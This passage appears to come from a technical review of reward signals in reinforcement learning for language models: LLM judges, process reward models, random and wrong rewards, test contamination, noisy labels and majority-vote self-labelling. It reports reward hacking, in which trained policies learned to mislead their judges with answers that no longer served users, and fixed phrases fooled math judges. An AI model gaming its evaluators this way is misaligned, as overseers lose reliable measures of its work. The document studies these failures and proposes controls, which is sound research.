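Among judges without reasoning, larger ones raised the peak and delayed the collapse, but neither larger size nor a KL penalty prevented it. More reasoning seemed to help. An 8-billion-parameter judge that generated about 43 tokens of reasoning led to worse hacking than one that generated about 200, and the best judge generated nearly 1,000. However, the reasoning judges needed as many GPUs as the policies they were training.

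But the apparent success of the reasoning judges was largely another form of reward hacking. Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. When Liu and colleagues read one policy's answers after the jump, they found that it had learned to mislead gpt-oss-120b as well as its own judge. Its answers no longer did what users had asked. Changing the instructions for gpt-oss-120b didn't solve the problem. The same policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, also scored 89.6% for creative writing on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 is the judge. That is close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model.

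The smaller judges trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may have picked up some of its weaknesses. A policy that learned to exploit those weaknesses would also get undeserved high scores from gpt-oss-120b, so the simulated true reward would rise along with the training reward. This would explain why judges trained only on gpt-oss-120b's grades led to visible hacking, while those trained on its reasoning appeared to succeed.

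This weakness affects mathematics as well as open-ended tasks. Huang and colleagues found that fixed phrases can win approval from some mathematics judges, and that exploiting such weaknesses has caused training to collapse. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the problem without a perfect evaluator by planting known biases in a judge, so researchers know in advance which kind of hacking to look for.

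### A process reward model that keeps learning

Judges and rubrics usually give one score to a whole answer. A process reward model can instead indicate which steps of a long solution were good, but training one normally requires labels for individual steps, which are expensive to collect. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) gets around this by training a model only on whether whole answers are right, in a form that also provides a score for each token:

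$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the scoring model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it and $\beta$ sets the scale. The score for the whole answer is the sum of its token scores. Training raises this sum for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. If the scoring model assigns a token twice the probability that the reference model does, the token's score is $0.69\beta$.

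*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) uses this idea in a training method called PRIME, which is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the scoring model rates every token in the current batch of rollouts and is updated using the verifier's verdicts on those rollouts as labels. The policy learns from both the token scores and the verdicts. Because the scoring model keeps training on the policy's latest answers, it may correct its own errors that the policy has begun to exploit. It can't correct the verifier's errors, because the verifier supplies its labels.

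Reinforcement learning with PRIME raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's average result on several reasoning tests by 15.1%. The trained policy also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven tests with a tenth as much training data. These comparisons measure the whole training method, so they don't show how much the token scores improved on training with the verdicts alone.

### Using step scores only when the verifier gives no signal

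In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) compared several ways of using a fixed process reward model with 7 billion parameters. One replaced the verifier's reward with the product of the step scores. Another, which they call a gate, used this product only when the verifier had rejected every rollout for a problem, which would otherwise leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct after training.

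| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Verifier, with the product behind a gate | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 67.7% | 34.0% |

When the process reward model replaced the verifier, its scores rose quickly but the share of correct answers barely changed. The gate prevented the damage by using the step scores only in groups where the verifier gave no signal. Those groups were common because the starting policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH training problems. The large loss in the table nearly disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter policy, which reached 92.0% on GSM8K with the product alone and 92.3% with the verifier.

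VeriGate also changes the update by crediting each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, then comparing these totals across the group. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, they receive 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. This rewards a step that leads to good reasoning later, but it also rewards having more steps. The first of six steps that each score 0.5 receives 3.0, while the first of three steps that each score 0.9 receives only 2.7.

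Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to all these totals doesn't change the update. But adding a bonus to each step's own score raises the totals more for early steps and longer solutions, so the proof doesn't rule out hacking through extra steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes PURE, a method that avoids adding up later scores because doing so magnifies their errors. In VeriGate's own tests, adding up later scores raised accuracy by 1.2 points on GSM8K and 3.2 points on MATH-500.

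The reported improvements over the verifier alone, about 20% for the smaller policy and 12% for the larger one, are averages of the relative gains on six tests. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. Nearly 70% of the smaller policy's 3.0-point gain comes from AMC, a set of competition problems on which its accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%.

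## Random, wrong and self-generated rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised a policy's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, even though such rewards don't depend on the policy's answers. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics that started at 49.4%, on the DeepScaleR problems for 300 steps. They used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty, and changed only the reward between runs.

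| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matching the answer key | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
| Wrong | Matching a wrong answer that the untrained model favoured | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | +13.8 |

On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each raised accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which contains problems written after the model's training data ends, the four substitutes for correct rewards changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

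Random, wrong and format rewards almost always failed with other model families. Two OLMo2 models barely changed with these rewards and improved substantially only with correct ones. Llama models improved little or got worse. The gains therefore depend on something the Qwen models learned before reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about what it is and how a random reward brings it out.

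### Habits that clipping might strengthen

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500 problems, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have produced about half of the actual gain, raising overall accuracy to 59.5%.

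Shao and colleagues also induced the habit directly, by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Egashira and colleagues' policies collapsed when a verifier rewarded the word "python", so the habit helps only models that are good at it.

It is less clear why random rewards would strengthen a habit. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the expected advantage is zero for every answer. The effect can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers happening to be right, because most of the penalised answers are then right too.

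Shao and colleagues' explanation is clipping, which limits how much one batch can change a token's probability. With their limit of 20%, a token that starts at 2% has bounds of 1.6% and 2.4%. Positive advantages have no effect above the upper bound, and negative advantages have no effect below the lower bound. A token that starts at 85% has a lower bound of 68% and an upper bound of 102%, which it can never reach. Clipping can therefore push this token's probability up but never down, which slightly favors common habits over rare ones.

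When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, but the test had weaknesses. Two of the three ways of removing clipping also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight, which would slow any change. The third produced erratic runs, some of which still reached high accuracy.

### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the model had already seen the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models reproduced the rest word for word.

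| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, often without enough information to work out the answer. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, it correctly answered only 2% of the truncated problems. This gap is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in its training data.

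To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each. With correct rewards, the model's score on new problems rose steadily and passed the untrained model's best-of-16 score. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on 5-step problems, but these faded on 10-step problems. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the policy.

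Contamination and clipping can both be part of the explanation. As Wu and colleagues argue, a memorised answer consists of high-probability tokens, which clipping would favour. On their 10-step problems, a typical token had a probability of about 50%, so clipping limited both increases and decreases in its probability.

Some of the gain comes from recovering accuracy lost to the prompt format, rather than from memory or reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much worse when its input includes a chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to its accuracy without the template. Shao and colleagues report in a blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt raised MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training,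 nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in Qwen that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also happen if the model had learned to solve it. The study therefore can't establish that the gains come from memory.

### Does a model only need to be strong enough?

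Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both explanations. When they repeated the random-reward experiment several times with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, the opposite of the earlier result. In the runs without clipping, the policy's outputs also became more varied, so narrowing towards outputs it already favoured can't explain those gains.

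They also calculated that clipping is too weak to matter, but the calculation covers only a single update. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens, and the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Under random rewards, the unclipped part points in a different direction each time and mostly cancels over many updates, while a bias from clipping would accumulate. The sum of random updates grows with the square root of their number, so a constant bias one seventeenth as large would catch up after about 300 updates (17² = 289). The calculation therefore doesn't rule out an effect from clipping, although the runs without clipping are good evidence that it isn't necessary.

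Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. Their main example outside the Qwen family is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs. Without clipping, it rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, then collapsed at about step 150. With clipping, it improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't make similar gains, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no real progress when trained on harder AIME problems.

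Two problems make the Llama result less decisive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The 65.6% starting score is suspiciously low. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 89.6% for the same model with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, whereas Chen and colleagues allowed 8,192. Part of the gain could therefore come from answers becoming short enough to fit within the limit.

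Their theory doesn't explain an improvement either. Suppose $n$ of a group's $G$ answers are right. Chen and colleagues define the damage as the push towards right answers that random rewards lose compared with correct ones. Its expected value is

$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 rollouts, the damage is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. The damage always equals the entire push that correct rewards would have given, so random rewards leave an expected push of zero at every level of ability. A strong model loses less only because it had less to learn from the problem. The theory can therefore explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they get better.

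### Evidence that separates the explanations

The contrast between old and new tests supports contamination as an explanation for the gains from random rewards. These rewards helped on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, where Qwen could complete truncated problems, but did little on AIME 2025, where it couldn't. Contamination isn't sufficient, however, because the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained little in Chen and colleagues' runs despite learning from the same data. Memory of exact answers doesn't fully explain the gains either. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, although it stopped writing code when they retold the problem as a different story.

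Wu and colleagues say that their arithmetic experiment rules out mathematical strength as the cause, because a strong model should also have improved there. But Chen and colleagues mean strength on the particular problems used, and the 10-step calculations were so hard that the model almost never got one exactly right. Neither explanation would lead to a gain there. Training with random rewards on new problems that the model already solves most of the time would separate the two explanations. If the model improves on these over many repeated runs, contamination can't be the cause.

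Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. Researchers agree more about what the gains mean. Shao and colleagues write in the 2026 revision of their paper that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Wrong labels that were partly right

An additional explanation for the 24.1-point gain from wrong answers is that many of those answers were right. Zhu and Kang (2026) found this in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* by checking the labels that Shao and colleagues had used. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the matching rule failed to recognise an equivalent form.

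Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, then removed any label that either a rule or a language-model judge matched to a valid answer. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. Finally, they checked 100 labels by hand and found none that were correct.

Compared with training on clean labels, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong labels lowered its score by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. It did no better than a policy trained on format rewards. Averaged over the tests, the drop grew from 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong to 9.8 when all were. With half of the labels wrong, five variants of GRPO still finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with clean labels. One of the five was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which was given the true error rate.

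This weakens Shao and colleagues' result but doesn't overturn it. The gap in MATH-500 accuracy between training on clean labels and training on wrong ones was 5 points in their experiment and 9 in Zhu and Kang's, which also used a learning rate ten times as high. Even with every label wrong, the trained policy was slightly more accurate than the untrained model when given one attempt per problem, but when given several, the share of problems it solved was up to 6.1 points lower.

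Real annotation errors did similar damage. BIRD is a dataset for Text2SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. The test set was also corrected, so errors in it don't explain the lower scores.

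### Why a favoured wrong answer does more harm than a random flip

Lv and colleagues' policy lost only 3.8 points when 40% of questions had flipped verdicts. Wrong labels have a different effect from flipped verdicts because they are permanent and because, in this dataset, they match answers the model already tends to give.

Suppose eight rollouts contain three right answers, four that say 12 and one that says 15. The table shows the advantages under different errors.

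| Reward | Right answers | "12" | "15" | On the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | The same direction |
| All verdicts flipped by chance | −1.29 | +0.77 | +0.77 | Probably correct again |
| Wrong label, 12 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | Wrong again |
| Wrong label, 731 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Still no update |

Random flips mostly cancel out over repeated visits, but the wrong label 12 pushes the policy in the wrong direction every time. With this label, the verifier accepts 80% of wrong answers to this problem and rejects every right one, so $J$ is −0.8. Each update makes 12 more common. If the policy never writes the wrong label, all eight rewards are zero and this process can't start.

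Zhu and Kang's training record fits this account. The average reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with clean ones, because the policy could reproduce its own most common mistakes more easily than correct answers. Training reward alone was therefore a misleading measure of label quality.

The wrong answers differ from problem to problem, which probably limits the harm on new problems. The policy can instead carry over the habit of completing its solutions and giving a clear answer. Shao and colleagues add that many wrong labels are close to the correct answer, so they may reinforce mostly sound reasoning.

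Random labels lowered accuracy more than favoured mistakes did. When Zhu and Kang replaced the labels with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. By the reasoning in the table, such labels should rarely cause an update, but when one of 16 rollouts matches by luck, it gets an advantage of +3.87. Random numbers can consistently reward only guessing whole numbers. This may explain the drop in accuracy, though Zhu and Kang didn't test it.

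### Majority votes as labels

A policy can also produce its own labels. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced by Zuo and colleagues, the policy answers each problem 64 times and the most common answer becomes the label. A rollout earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. TTRL trains on the test problems without their answers and updates the labels as the policy changes.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues ran the same method on ten models and found that it often failed outside the Qwen family.

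Gupta and Joshi report that only 37% of the majority answers used as labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. A reward can be right even when the label is wrong, because a wrong answer that doesn't match the label still gets 0.

Suppose the right answer is 20 and none of 16 rollouts finds it. Two say 12, and the other 14 each give a different wrong answer. The label is then 12, which is wrong. The two rollouts that say 12 wrongly earn 1, but the other 14 correctly earn 0, so 14 of the 16 rewards are right. Now take 100 problems, of which 37 have a right label and 63 look like this one. The number of right rewards is

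$$37\times16+63\times14=1474$$

out of 1,600, or 92%.

Despite this high figure, the update for the group with the wrong label reinforces only the wrong answer. Each rollout that answers 12 has an advantage of +2.65, and each of the others has −0.38. If training raises the number of rollouts that answer 12 from two to twelve of the 16, the average reward rises from 0.125 to 0.75, while the share of correct rewards falls from 88% to 25%. Once all rollouts agree, the rewards are exactly as accurate as the labels.

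Gupta and Joshi report that in a full training run by He and colleagues (2026), the accuracy of majority-vote rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. He and colleagues tried several rewards that a model computes from its own outputs. On large training sets, all of them eventually led to collapse, and even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps. These rewards can still help on small sets, such as the tests that Zuo and colleagues used.

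More votes correct only some of the wrong labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors caused by a small sample from errors that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong one 35% of the time, the right answer wins about two thirds of votes with 64 rollouts and nearly all of them with 1,000. If the percentages are reversed, more rollouts make the wrong answer more likely to win. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore monitors each problem for signs that the right answer is losing its majority.

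Correcting a wrong majority answer takes outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check answers, so that a common wrong answer can lose the vote. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the policy learned from a majority answer only if a proof checker accepted it. The policy averaged 35.40% over nine tests, compared with 35.56% when trained on correct labels. In another study, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

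### Controls for judging a reward by its final score

A high final score doesn't show that a reward was accurate. Random rewards have a $J$ of zero, yet on MATH-500 they produced 74% as much gain as correct rewards did. They also produced a larger gain than format rewards, which at least require the policy to give an answer.

If a new verifier raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 25 points in the same setting, it would achieve 86% of the gain that correct rewards produce over the untrained model. It would achieve only 47% of the gain that correct rewards produce over random rewards (3.6 of 7.7 points). Without the random-reward run as a control, the verifier would look much closer to perfect than it is.

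The published summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a standard check, along with tests on several model families. The results in this section suggest a fuller set of controls:

- Train the same starting model with random rewards and with format rewards, and repeat each run, because random rewards give erratic results.
- Measure the untrained model with its best prompt and with enough tokens to finish its answers. Otherwise, training gets credit for repairing a poor test setup.
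- Use problems written after the model's training data ends, and check older tests with truncated problems.
- Report how many problems the policy solves in several attempts as well as in one. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of self-generated rewards in which three models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7%, while their accuracy in one attempt stayed level or rose.
- Compare a sample of the rewards with trusted answers throughout training, and count the errors among accepted answers separately. In the majority-vote example, 92% of all rewards were right even though most of the labels were wrong.
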